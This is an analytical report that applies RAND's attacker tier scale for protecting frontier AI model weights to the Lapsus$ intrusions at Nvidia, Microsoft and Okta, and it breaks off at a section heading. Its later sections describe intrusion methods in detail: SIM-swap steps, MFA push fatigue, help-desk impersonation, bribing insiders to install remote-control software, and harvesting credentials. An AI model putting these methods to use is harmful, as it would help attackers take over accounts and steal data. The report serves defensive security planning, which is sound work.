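# What the Lapsus$ attacks imply for attacker tier models at frontier AI developers

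## What is an attacker tier model?

An attacker tier model is a scale that ranks attackers, or the operations they mount, usually by the attackers' money, people, time and access. Security planners use such scales to decide how much protection is enough. They pick the rank of attacker they need to keep out, choose defences that would probably stop an attack of that rank, and accept that a stronger attack might get through. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, sets out a detailed scale of this kind for AI companies.

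Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. For a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, the weights concentrate the value of the computing power, data and engineering that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves who copy the weights avoid those costs. They still need hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running models of that generation below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Once thieves can run the model, nobody can monitor or restrict how they use it.

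Some intruders get into a company's systems through software flaws. The most prized is a zero-day, a flaw the vendor has not yet found or fixed. Other intruders use identity attacks, in which they take over a legitimate person's account, session or phone number and log in as that person. The usual obstacle is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires something beyond a password, such as a code or a hardware key. An attacker can trick an employee into typing a code into a fake site, or can receive it directly after a SIM swap, which moves the victim's phone number to the attacker's SIM card. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a FIDO2 key, prevents the fake-site attack because the key is cryptographically tied to the real site. An attacker can also work through an insider, an employee or contractor with legitimate access, who may act alone or may cooperate because someone has bribed, coerced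 or deceived them.

Lapsus$ was a loose group, at least some of them teenagers, active in 2021 and 2022. Its members reached sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta, Samsung and other large companies, and RAND (2024) lists SIM swaps and spearphishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person or organisation) among their methods. Their record raises the question of whether planners who use a scale that ranks attackers mainly by resources rate such a group too low, and so leave a developer open to attacks it could have expected.

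### Why RAND wanted ranks

RAND ranked attackers to help AI companies plan security in increments. By 2024 several companies had published policies that tie the safeguards around a model to what the model can do. A model with few dangerous abilities needs modest protection, while one that could help its users with cyberattacks or biological weapons needs much more. A company with such a policy has to be able to say what each increment of security achieves, and many of the policies did so by naming the kind of attacker the company should be able to keep out. They did not yet contain concrete plans for the security measures, and RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

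General security frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had been moving away from fixed levels and towards asking each organisation to define its own requirements. RAND accepted this approach where a company mostly bears its own losses. But where a theft could harm the public, two companies that set their own requirements may reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker, and outsiders have no way to compare them. RAND therefore wanted a "shared language" between AI developers and policymakers.

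RAND also warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw a security team's attention away from the organisation's own needs and towards somebody else's list. RAND therefore described its levels as calibration for security teams, not as a standard or a compliance regime.

### Five ranks of attack and five of defence

RAND ranks attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop attacks with the same-numbered operational capacity.

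| Operational capacity | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None | SL1: likely to thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None | SL2: likely to thwart most opportunistic professionals |
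| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for the syndicate, significant for the insider | SL3: likely to thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | No separate condition | SL4: likely to thwart most such operations |
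| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, with the same state resources | State-level access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The figures are rough ceilings. For example, an operation belongs to OC2 if it is at most about as capable as one competent person with several weeks and $10,000. RAND treats the ranks as thresholds along a continuum. It treats the titles as illustrations, and the definitions take precedence wherever the two conflict.

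The scale ranks operations, so one attacker can appear in several tiers. A capable hacker group operates at OC1 or OC2 when it attacks many targets at random, and at OC3 when it spends months on a single target. OC3 also covers operations by well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most.

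The ranks are unevenly spaced. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Between OC2 and OC3, the team also grows from one person to ten, and the time from weeks to months. An operation by three or four people with little money and plenty of time falls between those two ranks. For such cases, RAND advises planners to pick the rank that fits best and adjust their defences where it fits poorly.

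To defend itself, a company at SL1 relies mostly on commercial products and good habits, such as single sign-on, MFA, access logs and a reputable cloud provider. At SL2 it applies known best practice everywhere. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, logs every sensitive interaction, reviews its vendors' security and requires a FIDO or hardware security key for sensitive actions. At SL3 even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software interfaces that make copying hard, and the company needs two independent layers of security. It needs four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL4 also adds an egress limit, in which hardware caps how much data can leave the systems holding the weights in a given time. At SL5 the company stores the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and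 that a company would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

### How the researchers scored 38 kinds of attack

To decide which defences belong at which level, the researchers first listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories, ranging from malicious code and stolen credentials to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. The researchers included a vector if they found a real case of its successful use. Otherwise, they included it if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public.

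RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. For each vector and each operational capacity, the experts estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of twenty percentage points. The researchers then showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate one another. The researchers encouraged participants to concentrate on scores they thought wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors.

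RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' opinions, not a mathematical average, because some experts gave ranges or verbal comments. The researchers overruled an expert only when the expert called an attack infeasible for a rank whose members had demonstrably carried it out more than once.

From the scores to the defences there is a simple rule. A control that blocks a given vector enters the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. In other words, a defence becomes part of the package as soon as attackers of that rank have better than about a one-in-five chance. These are the scores for some of the vectors that matter most to identity attacks and insiders, with zero-days for comparison:

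| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploitation of exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
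| Extorting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Under the rule, defences against zero-days start at SL2, defences against bribery at SL3, and defences against planted job candidates at SL4. RAND also adjusted the packages in repeated rounds with the experts, because controls depend on one another and need backup in case one fails.

### Social engineering and bribery

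Social engineering means manipulating employees into doing something that lets an attacker in, such as giving up a password or approving a login. It scores 3 for OC1, which means the experts gave an amateur with a few days and $1,000 roughly even odds of getting a useful step closer to the weights. That is the highest score for amateurs in the table, shared only by exposed credentials and flaws that the company has neglected to patch. The score rises to 4 for OC2 and to the maximum for OC3 and above.

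These odds already account for MFA, because the hypothetical victim has the SL1 controls and MFA is one of them. RAND explained that MFA helps less than companies expect because slightly more advanced social engineering gets past its most common forms. Criminals could rent a phishing service that did this for a reported $400 a month, which is within even an OC1 budget. Security keys are the remedy, but they are only added at SL2, so a developer that stops at SL1 has a weaker kind of MFA that its attackers can often beat. A strict reading of the rule would have put security keys at SL1, since amateurs already score well above 1. The experts' judgement seems to have moved them to SL2.

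Bribery scores very differently, with 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. The experts thought that a lone professional with $10,000 has at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding by bribing an employee, while a syndicate with $1 million has a 60 to 80 per cent chance. Extortion follows the same pattern. No other vector's score in the table rises by more than two points between neighbouring ranks.

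The judgement that small crews cannot bribe is therefore important. Under the rule, a score of 2 for OC2 would have moved the first controls against bribery from SL3 down to SL2. It is hard to tell how firmly the experts held that view. Across all vectors, they agreed more closely about the weaker attackers than about states. But human intelligence, the category that includes bribery and extortion, was among those on which RAND recorded the most varied opinions, while opinions on the digital categories varied little.

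### Where insiders fall

RAND explicitly left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it says they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. It adds insiders and crime syndicates at SL3.

A syndicate in OC3 has ten professionals, a large budget and no foothold in the company. An insider may have no budget and little hacking skill, but has a badge, an account and perhaps a senior post on the research team. RAND grouped the two because robust defence against either costs about the same. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so SL3 requires both those that would stop the syndicate and those that would stop the insider.

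The main measures against the insider are to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights, make those who remain use interfaces that resist copying, and run an insider threat programme that monitors for unusual behaviour. Some experts wanted to cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND points out that these measures also hinder outsiders who pose as insiders or who have got into an employee's devices. A successful identity attack gives an outsider this kind of access. A developer at SL2 has security keys to keep an impostor from logging in, but fewer means of limiting what the impostor can do afterwards.

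The rank of an attack through an employee also depends on how the attacker gets the employee to cooperate. Deception counts as social engineering, which is feasible from OC1. Payment and threats count as bribery and extortion, which become feasible at OC3. An employee who acts alone is an OC3 threat by definition. The attacker may end up with the same account and permissions in all of these cases, but a developer that has built to SL2 has planned for deceived employees and not for bribed ones.

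Insiders are also the one exception to ranking by resources, since access alone raises them to OC3. The definitions do not specify which tier applies to a small outside group that bribes an employee for access. Its budget and size place it in OC2, where RAND assumes no prior access and rates bribery at 1. But once the employee accepts the bribe, the operation includes an insider, which is characteristic of OC3.

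### What the scores assume

RAND puts all attackers on a single scale. Funding, skill, numbers, infrastructure and access can vary separately, and RAND acknowledges that it combined them into one ranking to allow a rough comparison. The ranking is also cumulative, so each operational capacity is defined to include all those below it. An attacker who is excellent at one thing and poor at everything else doesn't fit naturally on this scale. Planners who rank such a group by its budget will underestimate its best skill, and those who rank it by that skill will credit it with abilities it lacks.

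Each score also describes one operation against one target. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success grows when many attackers of a rank are likely to try. If ten crews independently attempt bribery, each with a 10 per cent chance of success (the middle of the lowest band), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A single operation with that chance would score 4. Weak attackers are presumably more numerous than strong ones, so a score of 1 at OC2 understates the risk from OC2 attackers as a group.

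The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security. If a vector involved defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company had that defence. The odds should be lower against a developer with stronger protection, but RAND did not publish a second set of scores for that case. The experts counted an attack as a success if it made real progress towards the weights, even if several more steps had to follow. Running code on a random office computer with no useful permissions did not count. A score of 5 for social engineering is therefore not an estimate of the chance that someone steals a model.

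Each score depends on whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to try, given the costs and risks. A low score for bribery could mean that small crews lack the money or that they fear offering a bribe will expose them, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. If fear accounts for much of the low score, a crew that cares little about arrest would do better than its rank suggests.

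RAND gives two different explanations of whose ability the score measures. A note to the table defines it as that of an arbitrary actor of the given rank, while the guidance on interpreting the scores uses the actor in that rank who is most capable of the attack in question. The second reading makes more sense for OC3, which includes both syndicates and disgruntled employees, because an average of the two would not describe any actual attacker. It also makes the 1 for bribery at OC2 a strong claim, since it means that even the most persuasive small operator will fail at least four times in five.

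Finally, the experts judged each vector in isolation and as things stood at the time. The researchers said the scores do not capture an attacker's ability to combine vectors creatively, although that ability influenced the security levels indirectly, through the experts' advice. They marked social engineering as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly, and warned that the assessments as a whole may underestimate the threat. Most of their reasons concern states, whose best operations rarely become public.

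### The scale in 2026

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND later applied the scale to a second kind of secret, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

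The definitions of all five operational capacities and all five security levels are unchanged from 2024, including the pairing of syndicates with insiders at OC3, but the labels and the content of the defences have changed. The 2024 levels became weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5), and a parallel set of insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) adds further measures. A company may aim for different levels in each set, for instance WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how.

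The new list has 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how, such as drawing secrets out of staff in conversation and the risk from former employees. Twenty experts contributed through a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person. They rated each vector as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. These scores therefore appear to reflect how many experts thought an attack feasible. The 2024 scores estimated an attack's chance of success, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

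The experts' view of the weakest attackers was, if anything, starker than in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that several attack vectors were feasible for every rank down to OC1, including social engineering, exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees and compromised software suppliers. They attribute this mainly to the defender's human and process failures, and less to the attacker's technical skill. The workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence as the highest-priority threat.

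This moved a few personnel measures down the scale. ISL2 includes formal exit procedures for departing employees, a measure listed under insider threat mitigation. Behavioural monitoring, screening of new hires and the insider threat programme as a whole still begin at ISL3.

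## What did Lapsus$ do at Nvidia, Microsoft and Okta?

Lapsus$ emerged as a named group in the second half of 2021. It first attacked South American organisations, then international companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, Microsoft, and Okta, whose software companies use to log their employees in. On a Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers, the group announced its attacks, asked employees of target companies to sell access, and held polls on whom to attack next. Much of the record therefore began as the group's own boasts, some better confirmed than others.

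The fullest official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a US panel of government and private-sector experts, heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, although some known victims declined to take part. It did not try to attribute any attack conclusively to Lapsus$. Members moved between groups that used much the same methods, so the Board studied the whole class of attackers, including ransomware and extortion groups such as Yanluowang and Karakurt. Unless the Board names Lapsus$, a technique in its report may have been used only by other groups. Microsoft's narrower account, published in March 2022, is the better guide to the group's own habits because it is based on the company's tracking of Lapsus$, which it labelled DEV-0537.

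### Nvidia, February 2022

The attackers claimed to have taken one terabyte of Nvidia's data. According to outside reports that the Cyber Safety Review Board relied on, they released about 150 gigabytes, including proprietary information, so outsiders could examine at most about 15 per cent of what they claimed. The group may have held the rest or inflated the figure to make its threats more frightening. The Board refers only to "a technology company", but titles in its footnotes identify Nvidia.

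Lapsus$ also exposed the data of 71,000 Nvidia employees, according to a news report that the Board cites. The Board doesn't say how much of this was login credentials, which can give attackers access to other systems, and how much was ordinary personnel data.

Two code-signing certificates are the best-documented part of the theft. A software company signs its programs with such a certificate so that computers can check who made them. Anyone who steals the certificate and its secret key can sign a program in the company's name, and security software may then let it through. By mid-March 2022, the security company Malwarebytes was reporting malware signed with Nvidia's certificates. Other companies could inspect those files themselves, but not the terabyte of data that Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen. The Board also describes attackers who used certificates stolen from another victim to sign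 malicious drivers, which then disabled security software. It does not name that victim, and its source attributes the technique to a different group, Scattered Spider.

Lapsus$ first threatened to publish confidential data unless Nvidia issued an update that removed its products' limit on cryptocurrency mining. When this failed, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Board could not establish whether anyone paid.

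The Board's account of the case leaves out how the attackers got in, how they moved through Nvidia's network and how long they stayed. The best guess, given what the group did elsewhere, is that they used a bought or stolen login, but the case is poor evidence for any particular method of entry. It does support the conclusion that the group got far enough inside a leading chip designer to take signing certificates, which a company would normally guard closely.

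### Microsoft, March 2022

In March 2022, Lapsus$ announced that it had broken into Microsoft and taken some of its source code. Microsoft confirmed that the attackers had compromised a single account, which gave them limited access, and said that no customer code or data was involved. It did not say how they had taken over the account, only that the tactics matched those it had seen the group use elsewhere.

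The Cyber Safety Review Board puts the theft at approximately 37 gigabytes of Microsoft source code from more than 250 projects, which Lapsus$ offered as a public download through its Telegram channel. The Board cites a BleepingComputer article whose headline called the code "alleged". Microsoft published no figure. It said that its security doesn't depend on keeping source code secret and that viewing the code does not increase risk, a reassurance that an AI developer could not give about its model weights. With that statement, Microsoft came close to conceding that the attackers saw some of its code.

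Lapsus$ helped end its intrusion at Microsoft by announcing it publicly. Microsoft was already investigating the compromised account on the basis of threat intelligence, but the announcement made its security team act faster, and the team cut the attackers off mid-operation. It is impossible to tell how much longer the investigation would have taken without the announcement. A thief who wanted the code for its own sake would have kept quiet. If the reported figure of 37 gigabytes is right, the attackers had taken a good deal of data before the team stopped them.

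### Okta, January 2022

The Okta intrusion came to light in the same week as Microsoft's but had happened two months earlier. Some of Okta's customer-support engineers came from a contractor, Sitel, which had acquired another support company, Sykes, in 2021. The attackers got into the old Sykes part of Sitel's network and from there reached the computer of an engineer who handled support for Okta. Through that computer they reached the internal tools Okta's support staff use to help customers. The Board considered Okta's customers the real target.

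The attackers entered Sitel with compromised credentials, according to documents that the security researcher Bill Demirkapi obtained and TechCrunch reported on (relayed in Dissent, 2022, *Lapsus$ found a spreadsheet of passwords as they breached Okta, documents show*). iTnews' *Lapsus$ hackers exploited Okta supplier's security lapses* uses the same leak, which contained a timeline by the forensic firm Mandiant, to describe how the attack spread inside Sitel. On 19 January an attacker began exploring a compromised computer and made little effort to hide. The attacker relied mostly on free tools from the code-sharing site GitHub, used two of them to shut down the computer's security software, and ran the well-known program Mimikatz to extract credentials for other systems. The attacker also created backdoor accounts and set Sitel's email to forward to outside addresses. Okta did not dispute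 that the leaked timeline was genuine, according to VentureBeat's *Okta says document appears to be part of report on Lapsus$ breach*.

The leak also mentioned that the attacker had found a spreadsheet named "DomAdmins-LastPass.xlsx". LastPass is a password manager, and the file name suggests a list of administrators' passwords exported from it. Sitel Group denied this in *Response Regarding the Lapsus$ Breach* (2022), saying that the file listed account names and the dates of password changes, held no passwords, and did not contribute to the incident. TechCrunch also seems to have softened its claim, since Dissent reproduced its headline with the words "a spreadsheet of passwords", while the Board cites the same article as "a spreadsheet of accounts". The Board still uses the file as its example of administrators' passwords kept in a spreadsheet. Only the file itself would show whether it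 held passwords, but on the published evidence the example is weaker than the Board's wording suggests.

Okta (2022) published a detailed timeline the day after Lapsus$ released its screenshots, and Okta (2022) followed in April with the conclusions of a forensic firm it had hired. Together with the leak and Sitel's statement, they give this sequence:

| Time (UTC where an hour is given) | Event | Basis |
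|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2022 | The attackers' five days of access to Sitel begin | Sitel's forensic firm; Okta checked the dates against its own analysis |
| 19 January | An attacker starts to explore a compromised Sitel computer | Leaked documents, via iTnews |
| 20 January, 23:18 | Okta receives an alert about a Sitel engineer's Okta account | Okta |
| 21 January, 00:28 | Okta ends the engineer's sessions and suspends the account | Okta |
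| 21 January | An attacker controls one support engineer's workstation for 25 consecutive minutes | Okta's forensic firm, via Okta |
| 21 January, 05:57 | Sitel engages outside investigators | Sitel Group |
| 10 March | The investigators deliver their report to Sitel | Okta |
| 17 March | Okta receives a summary | Okta |
| 22 March, 03:30 | Lapsus$ publishes screenshots of Okta's internal tools | Okta |
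| 22 March, 12:27 | Okta receives the full report | Okta |

The alert of 20 January concerned a failed attempt to log in. Someone at a new location had added a password to the engineer's Okta account, but the engineer did not accept the MFA challenge, so the login failed. In the successful intrusion, an attacker used remote desktop software to take control of an engineer's computer that was already logged in to Okta, so MFA could not stop them. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a computer left unattended in a coffee shop.

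The attacker reached SuperUser, an internal application for routine support work. According to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), support engineers could see limited data, such as support tickets and lists of users. They could not create or delete users, or download customer databases. They could trigger a reset of a customer's password or MFA, but could not choose or see the new password. To exploit a reset, an attacker would also have needed access to that person's email account. Okta offered this as reassurance, but it is less reassuring against Lapsus$ than against most intruders, because Microsoft had observed the group breaking into the personal email accounts of its targets' employees.

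### From 366 customers to two

Okta's public account of the damage changed twice within a month. In *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims*, Bradbury (2022) wrote on 22 March that Okta's service had not been breached and that the company had detected an unsuccessful attempt to compromise a support engineer's account. Okta then said the intrusion could have affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5 per cent of the total. In April it reduced the number to two.

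The figure of 366 customers was an upper limit. Okta knew that the attackers had been inside Sitel for five days but did not yet know which of Sitel's actions were theirs. It therefore went through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose Okta environment any Sitel employee had opened in SuperUser during those days. Most of this access was presumably ordinary support work, and Okta acknowledged that the count was too inclusive.

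The final investigation narrowed the attacker's access to 25 minutes on one workstation. In that time, Okta reported, the attacker opened two customers' environments and saw some other information in Slack, a messaging application, and Jira, a ticketing system. The attacker failed to change any settings, reset any passwords or MFA, or log in directly to any Okta account.

Okta paid for the investigation that produced the lower figure of two customers, and had an interest in the result. Lapsus$ had already disputed the company's account in March. ITPro's *Okta reveals full extent of LAPSUS$ breach as hackers announce hiatus* quotes the group's taunt that the results of a published outside investigation "would be very different". Okta later summarised the conclusions in public and gave the full forensic report to the customers it had first listed as possibly affected. Those customers had also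 received their own access logs, so they could check at least part of the finding. Two is therefore the better-supported count of customers whose environments the attacker opened, but it does not show what an intruder could have done with the same access and more than 25 minutes.

The intrusion ended quickly. Okta suspended the engineer's account 70 minutes after the alert, and Sitel reset passwords across the company on 21 January. iTnews says the attackers' five days of access began on 21 January, but this looks like a mistake, since both Okta and Sitel's investigators say the access ended that day. But Okta waited two months for the full report, which arrived nine hours after the attackers had published their screenshots. Okta admitted that it had made a mistake in January by not recognising the risk to its customers, and that it should have pressed Sitel harder for information. It ended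 its relationship with Sitel and announced that it would directly manage every outside device with access to its support tools.

Two days after the screenshots appeared, the City of London Police announced seven arrests in connection with Lapsus$. Those arrested were aged 16 to 21, according to iTnews. The police charged two teenagers in April, but attacks under the Lapsus$ name continued until September 2022. A British court later found that an 18-year-old from Oxford had been a member and had leaked clips of an unreleased video game while violating his bail conditions (Lanterman, 2023). The Board found no sign that the group was active after September, though it could not rule out that members had joined other groups or changed their name.

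### How the group obtained logins

When investigators could trace the entry, Lapsus$ usually began with a real person's account. The group first studied its target, and Microsoft saw it collect information about employees, team structures, help desks, suppliers and how companies handle crises. Some members also forged emergency requests from the police, exploiting a US law that lets phone and internet companies release user data at once when a public authority reports a danger to life. The Board found that members used such requests to get sensitive information about people they planned to attack.

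Lapsus$ got logins by buying passwords and session tokens on criminal forums, running a password-stealing program called Redline, and searching public code repositories for credentials that programmers had left there by mistake. A session token keeps a user logged in after the password and MFA checks, so someone who copies a valid token can skip both checks.

If the group had only a password, it still had to get past MFA. One way was to enter the password repeatedly, sending a login approval request to the employee's phone each time. Some employees eventually pressed "approve". The Board reports that attackers in the wider class sometimes sent these requests late at night, and in a few cases messaged the employee on chat, posing as the help desk, to urge them to accept.

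SIM swaps defeated the codes that arrive by text message or phone call. The Board attributes the following procedure to Lapsus$ by name:

1. The group gathered the victim's name, phone number and account details, through forged emergency requests or from the hijacked accounts of telecoms employees and contractors.
2. It made the swap with the phone company's own customer-management tools.
3. It started a login or account recovery at an online service, which sent a code or a link to the stolen number.
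4. It used the code to take over the account.

The group also attacked employees' personal accounts, which employers don't manage and probably can't monitor. People often use a personal email address or phone number to recover a work password, so an attacker who controls either can sometimes reset that password. Microsoft saw Lapsus$ use this method.

The group exploited a similar weakness by calling help desks. A caller who sounded like a native English speaker posed as an employee and asked for new credentials, sometimes for an account with high privileges. The group used information it had gathered earlier, such as profile pictures, and could answer recovery questions about the employee's first street or mother's maiden name. Microsoft noted that many companies outsource their help desks and let the staff there raise an account's privileges. At those companies, a caller who persuades one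 contractor can gain administrator access through an ordinary account.

### Paid insiders

Lapsus$ openly advertised to buy access from employees of its targets and of the targets' suppliers and business partners. For a fee, the accomplice had to either hand over a login and approve the MFA prompt, or install remote-control software such as AnyDesk on a company computer. The software gave the attackers control of a machine that was already logged in, much as they had at Sitel, so they did not need to defeat MFA. There is no published evidence that the Sitel engineer took a bribe.

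The largest known offer was up to $20,000 a week, to people at telecoms companies who would carry out SIM swaps. The Board took this figure from a security company and from reporting by the journalist Brian Krebs. These accounts contain no evidence of what Lapsus$ actually paid, and a group given to boasting may have promised more than it could afford. One week at that rate would cost twice the entire budget RAND allows for an operation by a lone professional.

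Microsoft found that Lapsus$ had got into some organisations by recruiting their employees or their suppliers' employees. It did not say how many, and nobody knows how many people saw the group's advertisements and ignored them, so the success rate is unknown. That makes the finding hard to compare with RAND's low score for bribery by small operators.

The method also differs from the usual picture of bribery, in which an attacker approaches a chosen employee and risks being reported to the security team. With a public advertisement, willing employees identify themselves. Refusals do the attacker little harm, because most people who refuse never make contact, and the group had made no secret of its intentions anyway. The advertisement also warned the companies it named. But a security team can't tell whom to watch just from knowing that some employee might accept money, and the accomplice's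 login looks normal when it is used.

### From a foothold to the source code

Once it had an account, Lapsus$ typically connected its own computer to the company's virtual private network, the encrypted connection that staff use to work remotely. When a company accepted only registered devices, the group sometimes registered its own. It also routed its traffic through a commercial service with exits near the target. Security systems raise an alarm when one user appears in two distant places within a short time, and Microsoft concluded that the group chose nearby exits to avoid this alarm.

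The group then sought an account with more privileges. It used a free program to list all users and their permissions, and searched chat channels, shared documents, ticketing systems and code repositories for passwords and access keys. Staff often share these credentials there because a chat message is the easiest way to pass them on. The Board says this technique is prevalent across the wider class of attackers. Two of its examples, the disputed spreadsheet and a set of cloud access keys stored in Slack, come from press reports on the Okta breach. Microsoft's own observations are firmer evidence that Lapsus$ worked this way.

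When the search did not yield enough, the group exploited known flaws in internal servers that the victim had not updated, or attacked Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in many corporate networks. One security company told the Board that 40 to 60 per cent of Lapsus$'s compromises involved exploiting Active Directory. With administrator rights, the group could copy the entire database of user credentials. In some cloud environments, it created its own administrator accounts and deleted all the others, which locked the victim out.

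The attackers then downloaded the data they wanted and often deleted the victim's systems. Microsoft believed they did this to trigger the victim's emergency response. Group members joined the crisis calls and chat channels to learn what the company knew, and sometimes made their demands there. In other cases they demanded nothing and published the data.

Source code was a favourite target. Krebs on Security (2022) concluded from leaked chats that the group probably tried routinely to steal, and then delete, whatever code it could find. The motive is unclear from the chats, but Krebs suggested that members may have been looking for security weaknesses, filling orders from buyers, or treating the code as a trophy. The group's income is also unclear. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence of anyone paying Lapsus$ a ransom, while other experts said that some victims had paid.

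### Known flaws and no zero-days

The Board reported that researchers had observed no zero-days in the attacks it studied. Every software flaw they identified was already well known, and the vendor had published a fix. The finding covers only what investigators could see, so it doesn't rule out a zero-day in a case such as Nvidia's, where it remains unexplained how the group got in. But the group had little reason to buy or develop a zero-day when it could buy a working login or talk a help desk into issuing one.

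Some attackers in the wider class had more advanced tools. The Board mentions BlackLotus, malware that loads before the operating system and can therefore evade its defences, but does not connect it with Lapsus$. The tools that Microsoft and the leaked Sitel documents link to Lapsus$ are mostly free programs that anyone can download, several of which system administrators use in their daily work.

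## Which tier did Lapsus$ belong to?

RAND names Lapsus$ as an example of successful social engineering but does not rank the group. It defines operational capacity by people, time, money, infrastructure and prior access. There is some public information about each of these for Lapsus$, though very little about time and money. The table places the group on each criterion separately. It also includes results, which RAND does not use to rank operations, because people who call a group dangerous or amateurish are often judging it by its victims.

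| Criterion | What is known about Lapsus$ | Closest rank |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 to 10 known members in April 2022; the number working on any one target is unknown | OC2 to OC3 |
| Time per target | No published figure; quick moves from target to target, and five days inside Okta's contractor | OC1 to OC2 |
| Money | No known budget; offers of up to $20,000 a week to telecoms staff, with no proof of payment | OC2 to OC3 |
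| Infrastructure | Rented servers, commercial network services and publicly available tools | OC2 |
| Prior access | None of its own; sometimes bought from employees or from suppliers' staff | OC2 without an insider, OC3 with one |
| Results (not a RAND criterion) | Microsoft source code, Nvidia's signing certificates, sensitive information from Samsung and others | OC3 |

### Where the criteria disagree

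Infrastructure is the easiest criterion to settle. The Cyber Safety Review Board, drawing on Microsoft's tracking of Lapsus$, reports that the attackers rented servers from known cloud providers, which let them set up an operation quickly. Attackers in the wider class the Board studied generally used tools built by others. Some reused internet addresses and server software against several victims, which helped investigators link the attacks. This matches the personal infrastructure of an OC2 operation much better than the "major" infrastructure of OC3.

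The group's size suggests a higher tier, though not conclusively. One security company told the Board that Lapsus$ had eight to ten members, which is close to the ten people in RAND's definition of OC3. But that definition describes a team working on one operation, while the Lapsus$ figure covers the whole group. The Board could not establish whether some attacks were separate campaigns by individual members. If two members did most of the work on a given target, that operation was closer to OC2, even if more people belonged to the Telegram channel's inner circle.

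The group looks even weaker when judged by the time it spent on each target. It attacked dozens of companies and government agencies between late 2021 and late 2022, and the Board says it moved on quickly after each attack. Members could have worked on several targets at once, and research before a break-in leaves few traces, so some operations may have taken much longer than the victims could see. But there is no published case of Lapsus$ spending several months on one target, the time RAND allows for an OC3 operation.

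Money is the hardest criterion to apply. An OC3 budget would pay one telecoms accomplice $20,000 a week for 50 weeks, while an OC2 budget would soon run out. But one accomplice could carry out SIM swaps against employees of many companies, so the cost per target might have been small. Some attackers in the wider class also bought access from brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell access to them. The Board reports that some buyers paid with cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from earlier victims.

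Such a market makes it hard to say what an operation costs. RAND warns that the total cost of an attack is a poor guide to what states can do, because a state develops a capability once and uses it many times. Something similar applies to criminals who buy a login from a broker, because they benefit from the broker's skill and equipment for a fraction of what it would cost to build them.

Taken together, the criteria put the group's ordinary operations in OC2, and those with a well-placed insider at the lower end of OC3.

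### How a bribe changes the rank

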